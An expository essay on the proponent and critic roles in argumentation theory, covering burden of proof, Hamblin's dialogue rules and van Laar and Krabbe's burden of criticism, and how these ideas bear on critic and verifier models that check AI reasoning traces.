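# Proponent and critic: the division of labour in argument and its use in auditing AI reasoning

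## The two roles in an argument, and how AI reasoning is checked

Argumentation is the exchange of reasons for and against a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), it begins only when someone who has made a claim is asked for reasons or expects to be. Van Eemeren and Garssen's *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* gives a short example. One person says that we should replace Styrofoam cups with paper cups. A second person asks why, and the first answers that it would be better for the environment. The second asks how so, and the first answers that paper cups are biodegradable. The first speaker has now made three claims and may have to defend any of them, while the second has made no claims.

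The first speaker is the *proponent*, who asserts a claim, called the *standpoint*, and must defend it when asked. The second is the *critic*, who questions or objects. What the two say in public leaves them with *commitments*, statements they have to stand by for the rest of the discussion, whatever they privately believe. Van Eemeren and Garssen teach their students to disregard the arguers' motives. It makes no difference that one is a Democrat and the other a Republican, or that a divorce lies behind the quarrel. This makes the theory convenient to apply to machines, since there is no need to decide whether a program believes what it prints.

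A critic can do more than ask why. In an example from Walton's *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Olga asks Paul why his car is safe, and he answers that it has an airbag. She agrees that it does, which commits her to a claim Paul can build on, but says that the airbag does not make the car safe. Paul asks why not. Olga's opening question was a *challenge*, a request for reasons that does not assert the opposite claim. When she later says that the car is not safe, because its top speed is very high, she makes a *rejection* and becomes the proponent of her own claim.

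Many arguments also have a third party, such as a jury or an electorate. ICAR's *Argumentative Roles*, an entry from a French language research laboratory, gives a full role to this party, who does not yet accept either side's view and asks to hear more. The standard example is the *judge*, who decides after hearing the proponent and, where there is one, the critic. According to Walton, a party that cannot defend its own claim might dismiss the failure in private, but a judge or other audience will wonder why it made the claim at all. ICAR also separates roles from people. A person deliberating alone can take all three roles in turn, and if two people convince each other, they have only swapped roles and the question is still open.

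### Earlier ways of arranging the roles

In the fourth century BC, the critic's job was to refute a thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* reconstructs, mostly from Aristotle's *Topics*, a contest that members of Plato's Academy seem to have practised, probably in front of judges or scorekeepers. The answerer asserted a thesis. The questioner asked yes-or-no questions and tried to deduce a contradiction from the answerer's concessions. If the thesis is that courage always benefits the brave, the questioner might get the answerer to agree that courage has led some brave soldiers to their deaths, and then that nothing which leads to a man's death benefits him. Together, these concessions contradict the thesis.

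In *Topics*, Aristotle says the questioner should drive the answerer to "the most extravagant paradoxes" that follow from his position, while the answerer should make it look as if the position is to blame and he is not. The advice to the answerer relies on a distinction between two mistakes, taking up a wrong position and maintaining a position badly. This distinction also matters for AI systems, because they can reach a right answer by bad reasoning.

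Aristotle also described a form of questioning that tests people who claim to know a subject. The questioner does not need to know the subject himself, because anyone who does must have consistent beliefs about it, so a contradiction is enough to expose a pretender. A dialectical argument, as Aristotle defines it in *Sophistical Refutations*, reasons to the contradictory of a given thesis. The method's weakness is that the questioner's failure to reach that contradictory does not show that the thesis is true.

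Medieval logicians kept the two roles but changed the task. In an *obligatio*, a kind of disputation common in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, the opponent opens by positing a statement, usually a false one, and the respondent agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes further statements one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* sets out Walter Burley's rules, which are perhaps the standard ones. The respondent checks each new statement against the posited statement, everything he has conceded, and the opposite of everything he has denied. He must concede the new statement if it follows from these, and deny it if its opposite does. Otherwise he answers from his own knowledge, and says "I doubt it" if he doesn't know whether the statement is true.

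Under these rules, the respondent's answers can depend on the order of the proposals. Suppose the opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, then proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line. The posited statement doesn't settle this, but the proposal is true, so the respondent concedes it. The opponent then proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. This now follows, so the respondent concedes it too. If the opponent reverses the two proposals, both answers change. The respondent denies that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line, because he knows it does not. That denial and the posited statement together imply that Atlanta does not lie south of the line, so the rules require him to deny that it does, even though it is true.

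Under Roger Swyneshed's rival rules, the respondent judges each new statement against the posited one alone. The order of the statements then doesn't matter, but the respondent may have to concede several that cannot all be true together. Historians still disagree about the purpose of these disputations, in which nothing seems to be in dispute; some suspect that the academic thesis defence grew out of them. Under Burley's rules, a good performance shows that the respondent stayed consistent with his starting point, which he can do even if that starting point is false.

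In the modern model of "critical discussion", which van Eemeren developed with Rob Grootendorst, the proponent has to convince a doubter. The parties identify their disagreement, agree on their roles and shared starting points, argue, and then establish whether the defence has succeeded. Van Eemeren and Garssen count the difference of opinion as resolved only if the proponent gives up the standpoint or the critic no longer doubts it. They offer the model as an ideal for analysing real disputes, which are seldom so orderly. Aristotle's questioner needed a contradiction, but in this model even a perfectly consistent proponent fails if the critic still has a reasonable doubt.

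### What a critic model is and what it sees

A language model is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text a fragment at a time. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes such "reasoning systems" as solving problems by breaking them down into smaller steps. The written steps are the model's *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought. A *critic model* is prompted (given written instructions) or trained to find faults in another model's output. The model it examines is the proponent. Researchers tend to call the critic a *verifier* when it mainly returns a score or a verdict.

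A simple prompt can be enough to set up a critic. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the critic it is a meticulous logic expert and asks it to check each step of a proposed solution for contradictions with the conditions of the problem. The critic must end with a fixed line stating that the solution is correct or incorrect. A second prompt passes the criticism to a model that revises the solution. Other prompts also ask where the error is. In one from *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the critic must return the number of the earliest paragraph containing an error, or -1 if there is none. Another prompt from the same paper forbids the critic to solve the problem itself.

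*Trust but Verify* (2026) traces the practice back to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers to score candidate solutions to mathematical word problems. Lightman and colleagues later scored the individual steps, and Saunders and colleagues studied model-written critiques as a way to help people notice flaws. Unlike the critic in the disputations above, a verifier that only scores finished text gives the proponent no chance to reply. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier challenges weak or unsupported subclaims during a dialogue with the "prover". The system reports an answer with confidence only if the verifier has accepted it unchanged, and otherwise abstains. The two roles are deliberately unequal, unlike those in "multi-agent debate", where several models may each revise their answers after reading the others' arguments.

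A few researchers borrow directly from argumentation theory. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) examines models' moral reasoning using a catalogue by Walton and two co-authors, which lists common forms of argument and the questions that can defeat each.

A critic's results also depend on what it gets to see. A critic that sees only an answer must in effect solve the problem again to check it, while one that sees the reasoning trace can look for a step that does not follow. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) deliberately withholds the correct answer from its auditor, which evaluates only whether the steps support the conclusion.

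Checking the answer and checking the reasoning can give very different results. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a small language model attempt hard geometry problems sixteen times each. They took 195 problems on which at least one attempt had reached the right number, and gave a critic model one right-answer trace for each, without telling it that the answer was right. An answer key would have passed all 195 traces, but the critic found only 12 of the derivations supported by what the problem stated. It refuted 181 and was uncertain about two. A second model agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 they reviewed. The geometry model was weak, right on about a quarter of single attempts, and Yue and Qu selected the traces by a fixed procedure instead of at random, so the share of supported derivations,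 6 per cent, is not an estimate for models in general.

Some critics receive a reference solution too, which is a correct worked answer to the same problem. *ExComm* (2026) supplies one because some of its tasks depend on web searches, and a critic without the search results is prone to misjudge. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), the critic is told that the student model's answer is wrong. It must then quote the sentence where the reasoning first fails, word for word and in at most ten words. It may list up to five errors, but only ones it is certain of. A critic with a reference solution compares the answer with it at least as much as it questions the reasoning. This works for training and testing, where somebody already has the solution, but it doesn't help people who want an answer that nobody has yet.

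### Counting a critic's mistakes

A *false alarm* is an objection to something that is correct. A *missed error* is a fault that the critic passes over or endorses. (The common term "false positive" is best avoided, since some papers use it for the first of these and others for the second.) Suppose that a critic checks ten answers, six of them correct and four wrong, with this result:

| | Critic objects | Critic accepts | Total |
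|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 3 (sound objections) | 1 (missed error) | 4 |
| Answer is correct | 2 (false alarms) | 4 (rightly accepted) | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

*Precision* is the share of the critic's objections that are sound, here three out of five, or 60 per cent. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the critic finds, here three out of four, or 75 per cent. Neither figure is enough alone, because a critic that objects to all ten answers has perfect recall but a precision of 40 per cent, while one that objects to nothing raises no false alarms but finds no faults. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) therefore reports both the share of correct answers that the critic accepts (four out of six in the table) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and adds a score that penalises critics for doing well on only one of the two.

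Precision also depends on the proponent. If the same critic checks a hundred answers from a better model, only four of them wrong, then at the same rates it catches three of the four and raises false alarms about 32 of the 96 correct ones. Its precision drops from 60 per cent to under 9 per cent. The critic's score also depends on whether one counts answers or steps. A critic that rejects a wrong answer by objecting to a sound step succeeds if one counts answers, but if one counts steps, it has raised a false alarm and missed an error.

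### Four premises behind a separate critic

The case for giving the criticism to a separate model rests on four premises. The first is that the critic should not be the author. The theory of roles does not require this, since one person can alternate between proponent and critic. The premise must therefore be a claim about how models behave, namely that a model overlooks faults in its own reasoning that another model, or the same model reading it afresh, would notice.

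Using a critic to check AI reasoning also assumes that faults are easier to find than to avoid. Aristotle's examiner, who can expose someone's pretended knowledge of a subject without knowing the subject, is an encouraging precedent. If the assumption is false, a useful critic has to be about as capable as the proponent, and could just as well answer the question itself.

The third premise is that reading the critique helps a judge decide more accurately. The judge may be a person or a weaker model that could not have solved the problem alone. Even a critic that finds every fault will not help a judge who cannot tell its sound objections from its false alarms.

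Finally, the process needs a way to contain the critic's own errors, since the critic is also a fallible model. It can raise a false alarm that leads the proponent to abandon a right answer, or miss an error and make a wrong answer seem more credible. Someone or something has to check the objections, and checking them has to take less work than doing the whole job again.

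## Why the one who asserts must give reasons

Roman lawyers held that the duty to prove, or *burden of proof*, lies with the person who affirms, not the one who denies. The accuser stated the case and argued for it, the defender answered with a counter-case, and the accuser could then reply. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst extended this duty to ordinary discussion with the rule that a party who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked to. *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) tests this rule on untrained people.

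The burden of proof begins when someone challenges the standpoint and lasts until the proponent has defended or withdrawn it. It also covers the proponent's reasons, as in the exchange about paper cups. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2001), in *Strategic Maneuvering with the Burden of Proof*, exempt statements that both parties accepted at the outset, since these are common ground only because nobody disputes them. They also exempt the critic's doubts and questions, however serious, though the critic may have to explain what the doubt is about.

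### Doubt and denial

In a *non-mixed dispute* one party makes a claim and the other only doubts it, so only the first has anything to prove. In a *mixed dispute* the parties make opposite claims. If one person says that smoking is bad for your health and another says that it isn't, each must defend their own claim, and neither wins just because the other argues badly.

Both sides can gain by blurring this distinction. In an example from *I Don’t Have Anything To Prove Here*, someone says that journalists get more subjective every day. When asked how so, he asks the questioner to explain why they are as objective as they used to be, which the questioner never claimed. A critic can cheat in the opposite direction by denying a claim and then, when asked for reasons, pretending to have only doubted it. For critic models, the task often determines which kind of dispute they are in. The logic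 critic described earlier must end its report by calling the solution correct or incorrect, so it makes a claim either way and must give reasons for it.

When both sides have a burden of proof, one of them has to go first. It could be whoever raised the topic, proposed a change or attacked a common opinion. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would start with whichever claim is easier to defend, partly because it is often harder to prove that something did not happen than that it did. A woman whose partner accuses her of cheating can hardly prove that she never did. Her partner should therefore argue first, and she only has to answer his arguments.

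The 2002 study tested whether ordinary people share these norms by having 70 Dutch secondary-school pupils rate 32 short dialogues from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to keep it at 120. When Eric asks for Peter's reasons, Peter says that Eric should explain instead. The pupils found refusals like Peter's unreasonable, but judged them less harshly if the refuser was defending the status quo or a common belief. When people accused of wrongdoing left the proof to the accuser, the pupils rated the dialogues much like the ordinary reasonable ones, which averaged about 5.7. So the rule fits what people expect of each other, but ratings of reasonableness cannot show whether following it leads to true conclusions.

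### Hamblin's rules for "Why?"

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin turned the exchange of questions and reasons into a formal game, the Why-Because System with Questions. Walton (2011) sets out its rules in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*. Two players, White and Black, take turns, starting with White. Each has a *commitment store*, a public list of the statements they have made or agreed to. Players add a statement to their list by asserting it and remove it by retracting it.

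A player can make five kinds of move:

- assert a statement
- say "No commitment A", which retracts A or makes clear that the player does not hold it
- ask whether certain statements are true
- ask "Why A?", which requests an argument for A
- say "Resolve A", when the other player's store contains both A and its opposite

The last of these is useful to a questioner who, like Aristotle's, hopes to lead the answerer into a contradiction.

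In Walton's simplified version, a player who is asked "Why A?" may assert A, say "No commitment A", or offer a statement B together with "if B then A". Only the third reply is an argument. It adds both B and "if B then A" to his commitment store, and each can then be questioned in turn.

Hamblin also considered two stricter rules but made neither compulsory. The first would allow "Why A?" only if the hearer is committed to A and the speaker is not. This would prevent the journalist trick of demanding proof of a claim that the other player never made. The second would require every argument to start from statements that both players already accept. Hamblin called this "an unnecessarily strong rule", though an argument can hardly persuade someone who rejects its premises.

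The game has no burden of proof for the discussion as a whole. Hamblin replaced it with the simpler notion of *initiative*, which Walton describes as something like having the upper hand as the argument goes back and forth. Walton gives an example of how a player can lose it. Alfred says that Bob stole Kathy's rake, and Dana denies it. Dana asks why, and Alfred answers that Bob took the rake from Kathy's yard. Dana asks why again, and Alfred says that Mary saw him do it. Dana objects that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred could reply that an old lie is a poor reason to doubt Mary now, or ask Dana to prove that Mary lied. Instead he asks Dana to prove that Bob did not steal the rake, and Dana answers that Bob has a bill of sale for it. Nobody can steal his own rake, so Alfred has lost unless he can discredit the bill of sale.

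Alfred was entitled to ask, because Dana had denied the theft and the dispute was mixed. But he asked to avoid answering the objection about Mary, and he let Dana give the strongest argument in the exchange. If Dana had only doubted the theft, the demand would have been illegitimate as well as unwise.

Later systems tightened Hamblin's rules. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Erik Krabbe require a party whose assertion is challenged to give at least one argument for it in the next move, so repeating the assertion is no longer enough. Walton calls this a local burden, since it attaches to single assertions. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's pragma-dialectical rule sets a global burden, which attaches to the standpoint and lasts for the whole discussion. Criminal trials have both kinds of burden. The burden of persuading the jury stays with the prosecution throughout, but either side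 may have to produce evidence on a particular point.

Theorists disagree about what happens once the proponent has given a plausible first argument. Some, including the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, hold that the burden of proof shifts to the critic. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser say that only the initiative shifts. In their view, the critic must respond but can do so by asking a pertinent question, and still has no claim to prove. The proponent's burden ends only when every relevant question has been answered to the critic's satisfaction.

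In 2011, Walton added arguments that allow exceptions. Hamblin's "if B then A" comes from classical logic, where it allows none, but most everyday reasons do. Someone who takes a rake from a neighbour's yard has usually stolen it, but not if he had permission. In the standard example, birds generally fly and Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. A proponent who argues this way has met the demand for a reason but may still be wrong.

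### Three arguments for the unequal burden

One argument for placing the burden on the proponent is that people who assert something invite others to rely on it. Robert Brandom, quoted in Bronner's *Assertions Only?* (2013), says that a speaker takes on "the responsibility to show that they are entitled" to what they have asserted. Dare and Kingsbury's *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) describes a case that fits this argument. A handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters, so the householder offers his own. If the householder says his ladder is safe, he should be the one to show it.

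Dare and Kingsbury agree that the handyman bears the burden, but they put it on him because a fall would be so much worse than dirty gutters, not because he made the assertion. Let *p* be the probability that the ladder is safe, *b* the value of clean gutters and *c* the harm from a fall. Climbing is better than leaving the gutters alone only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If a fall is 99 times as bad as clean gutters are good, the handyman needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. He would need to be this sure even if nobody had said anything about the ladder. Reliance does justify a burden, but the size of the burden depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The same applies to a critic's objections, since people rely on those too.

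The next argument is that doubt adds no claim, so the doubter has nothing to defend. When Olga asked Paul why his car was safe, she committed herself to nothing. This argument is sound as long as the question contains no claim of its own. In *Burden of Proof*, Walton (1988) describes a member of parliament who asks why his constituents are the targets of "such savage and unacceptable cutbacks". The government replies that it is doing its best to retrain employees, which leaves the description unchallenged. It should have asked the questioner to show that the cuts were savage. The nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately compared this kind of mistake to that of an army that could have held its fort but marches out to fight and loses. A critic's burden therefore depends on what the question assumes as well as on whether it is phrased as a question.

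The third argument is that if doubters had to prove their side too, any assertion would stand until somebody disproved it. If one person said that Bob was a spy and another said that he wasn't, and neither could disprove the other, both statements would stand, although they contradict each other. Some claims would stand for ever. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, imagine someone who says that the Crimean War was faked. If he is shown historical documents, he can reply that they were faked too.

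Formal debating works this way. Dare and Kingsbury quote a debating society's guidelines, under which an argument, "however weak, stands until it is rebutted". The adjudicator cannot penalise a factual error that the other team missed. This makes sense in a contest of skill, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the motion was true.

This is the most convincing of the three arguments because it does not depend on the stakes or on how the critic words the doubt. But it shows only that a proponent cannot win by default, so the critic's failure to find a fault may still count for something.

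### When a lack of disproof is a reason

Someone makes an *argument from ignorance* when they conclude that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Textbooks list this as a fallacy, but Walton's 1988 paper gives cases where it is reasonable. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy, the investigators may tentatively conclude that he isn't one. Someone who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded should treat it as loaded.

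The burden of proof can also decide a case. A woman says she left a dress at the dry cleaner's, but she has lost her receipt and the cleaner has no record of the dress. The judge finds for the cleaner because the customer had to prove that she handed it over. She would commit a fallacy if she argued that the cleaner must have received the dress because he cannot prove he didn't.

When a search finds nothing, that is evidence that nothing is there to the extent that the search would probably have found it. In the earlier example, six of the ten answers were right, so an answer picked at random had a 60 per cent chance of being right. The critic accepted five answers, four of them right, so an answer it accepted had an 80 per cent chance. If the critic had accepted everything, the chance would have stayed at 60 per cent. So a critic's failure to find fault may be a good reason to trust an answer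 or no reason at all, depending on how many faults the critic usually misses.

### Asking "Why?" without end

Bronner imagines a conversation in which Abe says that it looks like it will rain tomorrow. Bea asks why she should think that's true. Abe replies that the weatherman said so, and Bea asks why she should believe that. Abe says he saw the weatherman say it on television, and she asks again. If every reason is a new assertion, and every assertion needs a defence once someone challenges it, Abe can never finish defending his claim. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued from this kind of regress that it is impossible to know that some things are true.

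Van Eemeren and Houtlosser treat it as a fallacy to keep repeating questions that the proponent has already answered satisfactorily. This rule doesn't stop Bea, because she asks about a different statement each time, even though she uses the same words. Common starting points would stop her, because Abe could argue his way back to something she already accepts. If she accepts nothing, Van Eemeren and Houtlosser would say there is no point in starting the discussion.

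Bronner's own solution is that Abe can sometimes answer by showing Bea something instead of making another assertion. If I say that my watch is broken and you ask why you should believe me, I can take it out of my pocket and show you. You may still ask whether the watch is really broken, but you cannot ask me to justify the watch, since a watch is neither true nor false. This works only for claims that people can check with their senses, and Bronner concedes that it does not stop another regress. Bea can ask why the weatherman's word is relevant, then why his training is relevant, and so on. Abe cannot end this regress by showing her an object, because she can question its relevance too.

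But the regress is less damaging than Sextus thought. Michael Rescorla argues in *Epistemic and Dialectical Regress* (2009) that it is not worrisome, and Rhode explains in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue* (2017) why it does not lead to general scepticism. The burden arises only when somebody challenges a claim, and few people are as persistent as Bea. A person may also reasonably believe something they can't establish to someone else, so Abe doesn't have to stop expecting rain just because he failed to satisfy Bea.

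Her questions are also a poor test of his forecast, because she would keep asking them even if the forecast were right.

### Whether some claims need no defence

Abe could also have refused to answer, though philosophers disagree about when he would be entitled to. *Dialectical egalitarians* hold that a speaker must defend or withdraw any assertion that someone challenges. *Dialectical foundationalists* hold that some assertions are privileged, meaning that the speaker need not support them until the challenger has given a reason to think them false. Candidates include "I have ten fingers", "the sky is blue by day" and "1 − 1 = 0".

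Rescorla (2009), in *Shifting the Burden of Proof?*, defends a broadly egalitarian view. Absurd challenges are an obvious difficulty for it. In a passage that Aijaz and colleagues quote, he imagines introducing himself at a cocktail party to a stranger who demands proof that his name is Michael. He would decline to answer. He says this would be a refusal to enter into reasoned discourse, which no more breaks the rules of that discourse than refusing to play chess breaks the rules of chess. Aijaz and colleagues think it makes little difference whether we say he has opted out or has no significant burden of proof.

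Walton deals with such cases by having both players accept a set of common-knowledge statements at the start, such as "Los Angeles is in California", which neither can later retract. Nobody has to prove these, much as courts accept well-known facts without evidence. This gives the foundationalist most of the practical benefit, but the statements are exempt from proof only because the players agreed to them. The method cannot help when the players disagree about what counts as common knowledge.

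According to Rhode, the usual arguments on both sides beg the question. Foundationalists complain that egalitarians let people challenge the obvious, which egalitarians do not regard as a fault. Egalitarians call foundationalists dogmatic for insisting on undefended claims, which foundationalism permits. Rhode therefore asks which rule better serves the purpose of the discussion. To find out what that purpose usually is, Rhode classified 110 articles from 22 leading philosophy journals, and in 95 per cent of them it was to persuade an opponent. Persuasion in this sense has to start from premises the opponent accepts, so telling a doubter that a claim needs no support will not persuade them. This is a good argument for egalitarianism where persuasion is the aim, and Rhode does not extend it beyond analytic philosophy.

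When the aim is truth, there are further reasons to be suspicious of privileged claims. Dare and Kingsbury argue that uneven burdens of proof belong mainly in law, debating and matters of safety, where something else matters more than finding the truth. They warn against such burdens in science, citing the case of stomach ulcers. In 1983, when the accepted cause was excess acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium. Marshall's report for an Australian medical society's annual meeting was one of only eight the society rejected from 67 submissions. The US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think doctors had placed too heavy a burden on the new theory.

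Aijaz and colleagues accept part of this but distinguish two burdens. An *attitudinal* burden requires people to have enough evidence for what they believe. If truth is the only aim, this burden is the same on both sides, because evidence that makes a claim more probable makes its opposite less probable by the same amount. A *dialectical* burden requires people to present their evidence to others. It can reasonably be uneven even in a search for truth, because people have limited time. An astronomer who mentions that the Earth is slightly flattened needs good evidence but does not have to present it each time, whereas someone who reports cold fusion must present theirs. In the ulcer case, this suggests that doctors could fairly ask Marshall and Warren to present their evidence first, but would have been wrong to require stronger evidence for the bacterium than for acid.

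The burden of proof can also fall more heavily on the side with better access to the evidence. Tax authorities ask taxpayers to document their income because the taxpayers have the records. Similarly, a model that has just produced an answer can usually set out its supporting steps with less work than a critic would need to reconstruct them.

Whether someone owes reasons for a claim also depends on the purpose of the discussion. The pianist Edward Steuermann once met a man who had written an essay to show that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did so himself, and the man called him a liar. According to Aijaz and colleagues, bystanders who want to know the truth can take Steuermann's word for it, since he is an authority on his own playing. If he and the man are trying to reach agreement, he owes some evidence, which he could easily supply with a piano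 in the room. Checking a model's reasoning is more like trying to reach agreement. The model's record of right answers may be a good reason for a user to trust it, but it doesn't resolve a critic's question about how a particular step follows.

None of this provides a general rule for deciding who has to prove what. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) looked to the law for one and considered rules based on the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it, and the consequences of error. He concluded that all of them fail on close inspection.

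## What the critic owes in return

A critic who only doubts a claim has nothing to prove, but the proponent may still want to know the reasons for the doubt. In *The burden of criticism*, Van Laar and Krabbe (2011) ask whether the critic has to give them. In their example, Bruce says that a test tube contains no living organism. Wilma asks why not, and he answers that it contains no phosphorus. She asks whether he is sure. Instead of presenting evidence, Bruce asks why she doubts his team's investigations.

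Bruce asks Wilma what is bothering her. He seems to be shifting his burden of proof, as in the conversation about journalists, but he doesn't ask her to show that the tube contains phosphorus, and he still has to defend his own claim afterwards. Her answer could save them both time. If she distrusts the test, he can explain how it works, and if she thinks somebody mixed up the tubes, he can show her the labels. Van Laar and Krabbe conclude that Wilma should normally answer if she can.

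They call this the *burden of criticism*, the duty to respond when someone questions one's criticism. Walton discusses the duty to criticise in the first place separately, as a "burden of questioning". Like the burden of proof, the burden of criticism depends on what the other party does, so Wilma has no duty to respond until Bruce questions her criticism.

### How much a criticism tells the proponent

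Criticisms differ in how much guidance they give the proponent about a suitable reply, which van Laar and Krabbe call their *directiveness*. A *pure challenge* gives the least guidance. If Wilma only asks why there is no living organism in the tube, Bruce learns that she wants an argument but not what kind.

A bare denial helps Bruce no more than that. In a *strong denial*, or rejection, Wilma says that there is life in the tube, and so takes on a burden of proof. In a *weak denial*, she says only that there may still be life in it, as far as Bruce has shown or is likely to show. She predicts that he will fail to convince her, but she need not believe that the tube contains life. Either way, Bruce learns more about her attitude but still has to guess at her reasons.

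The proponent learns more when the critic offers a *counterconsideration*, a possible circumstance that explains the doubt and shows what the proponent must rule out. A challenge that includes one is a *bound challenge*. For example, Wilma might ask whether Bruce is sure, given that arsenic might be replacing phosphorus. Bruce can argue that arsenic cannot replace phosphorus, or that the possibility makes no difference here, perhaps because the tube contains no arsenic either. If he doesn't see how her point bears on his claim, he can also ask her to explain the connection.

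Wilma gives still more guidance with a *counterargument*, in which she asserts the opposite claim and supports it. She might say that there is life in the tube because she put in some microbes that can live on arsenic. Bruce then knows exactly what he has to refute.

The last kind, the *argued challenge*, concerns something that participants in the discussion normally take for granted. Bruce's argument assumes, as biologists do, that life consists of six elements: carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur (CHNOPS). Wilma might say that recent findings make it time to doubt this. She would have to defend that claim, but she would not have to show that any organism lives without phosphorus.

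Critics can also give guidance about things other than the truth of a claim. They may say which terms they find unclear, or that they will take a speaker seriously once he practises what he preaches. Van Laar and Krabbe consider only guidance about which statements the proponent has to refute or support.

The prompts described earlier require critic models to give different amounts of guidance. A final line that calls a solution incorrect is a strong denial, but alone it doesn't help the proponent. The number of the first faulty paragraph shows where to look, but not what the reasoning there failed to rule out. To show that, the critic has to supply a counterconsideration, such as a case that the solution overlooks even though it meets every condition in the problem.

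### Naming a possibility without asserting it

Wilma can bring up arsenic without claiming that it is keeping anything alive. Nicholas Rescher called this *cautious assertion* and wrote it as †P, which means that P is the case for all that the other party has shown, or that P is compatible with everything the other party has said. If Bruce demands proof that arsenic can replace phosphorus, Wilma can decline, because she has only pointed out that his argument leaves the possibility open.

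Even a cautious assertion can be mistaken. If Bruce has already reported that he tested for arsenic and found none, that possibility is no longer open, and he can answer Wilma by repeating what he said. People can therefore check some of a critic model's objections fairly easily, by searching the reasoning trace for a step that already deals with the possibility the critic has named.

Van Laar (2014), in *Arguments that take Counterconsiderations into Account*, works out what a critic takes on by speaking cautiously. In his example, a proponent tells a parent that she ought to take her son to the movies. She asks why, and adds that her lawn may need cutting. The proponent can deny that the lawn needs cutting, or accept that it does but argue that she should go anyway because the film will be gone tomorrow. He can also dismiss a counterconsideration if it is too far-fetched to take into account.

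If one of these replies succeeds, the parent cannot just mention the lawn again. She has to accept that she should go, attack a different part of the argument, or give a new reason for her doubt. Van Laar calls this a *cautious commitment*. It is weaker than the commitment in an ordinary assertion, because she never has to prove that the lawn needs cutting, and weaker than a concession, because the proponent cannot use her remark as a premise.

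A successful reply also adds to the proponent's case. "You should take your son to the movies, because your lawn does not need cutting" would baffle a stranger, but it is a good reason to give a parent who has just mentioned her lawn. It removes only that doubt, though, and she may have others, so the proponent may not have finished defending his claim.

Van Laar's *Motivated Doubts* (2014) uses cautious assertion to object to Walton. According to van Laar, Walton assumes that a critic either asks a bare question or argues for an opposite position, and that she can attack some premises only in the second way. These premises are assumptions that nothing unusual is going on, such as the unspoken assumption that Tweety is a normal bird. On Walton's account, a critic who suspects that Tweety is a penguin would have to argue that he is. Van Laar would let her explain her suspicion instead, for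 example by mentioning that Tweety's owner keeps penguins.

Explaining a doubt takes much less than proving the opposite, and van Laar regards this as an advantage because he wants to encourage critics to speak up. The drawback is that a critic with a lively imagination and no evidence can name one possibility after another, and the proponent has to deal with each or persuade the critic that it is far-fetched.

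### When the proponent may question a doubt

How much the critic owes depends on whether she had already accepted the statement she is now challenging. Suppose that she challenges a statement T. Van Laar and Krabbe distinguish four possibilities:

- T is a *fixed concession*, which the two agreed at the start not to take back, such as an axiom in a mathematical discussion.
- T is a *presumption*, which the critic has accepted but may take back if she accounts for doing so.
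- T is a *free concession*, which she has let pass for the time being and may take back later.
- She has never accepted T, or has already taken it back.

People can accept a presumption without saying so. A vicar giving a sermon accepts for the occasion that God exists, and a biologist in a discussion with other biologists accepts that life is built from carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur (CHNOPS). Even a philosophical sceptic accepts the everyday assumptions of a chat while taking part in one.

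Challenging a fixed concession is a fallacy. In the other cases, there are three things the proponent might ask of the critic. He can ask her to explain her doubt ("What makes you doubt T?"), to argue for the opposite ("Why would T be false?"), or to justify making the challenge at all ("What entitles you to question T here?"). Van Laar and Krabbe's rules are as follows:

| The proponent asks the critic to | If T is a free concession or not accepted | If T is a presumption |
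|---|---|---|
| explain her doubt | He may ask, and she may decline | He may ask, and she must answer |
| argue that T is false | He may ask only if she has rejected T, and then she must answer | He may ask only if she has rejected T, and then she must answer |
| justify challenging T | He may not ask | He may ask, and she must answer |

Wilma had never accepted that there was no phosphorus in the tube, so the middle column applies to her original question. Bruce may ask why she doubts it, but she breaks no rule if she won't say. His job is to find a convincing argument, and hers is to keep her position consistent and respond to what he offers. Van Laar and Krabbe still think she ought to answer, since the discussion will go better if she does. They would call a refusal a weak move, like choosing the poorer of two arguments, but not a fallacy.

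If Wilma challenges CHNOPS, she has to answer Bruce. He may have entered the discussion only because he could rely on that assumption, and without it he must decide whether to go on and what kind of argument to look for. He may also ask her to justify the challenge. She would then have to show that biology has changed enough to make the assumption worth questioning. The same reason will often answer both requests, and the two can then go back to arguing about the tube.

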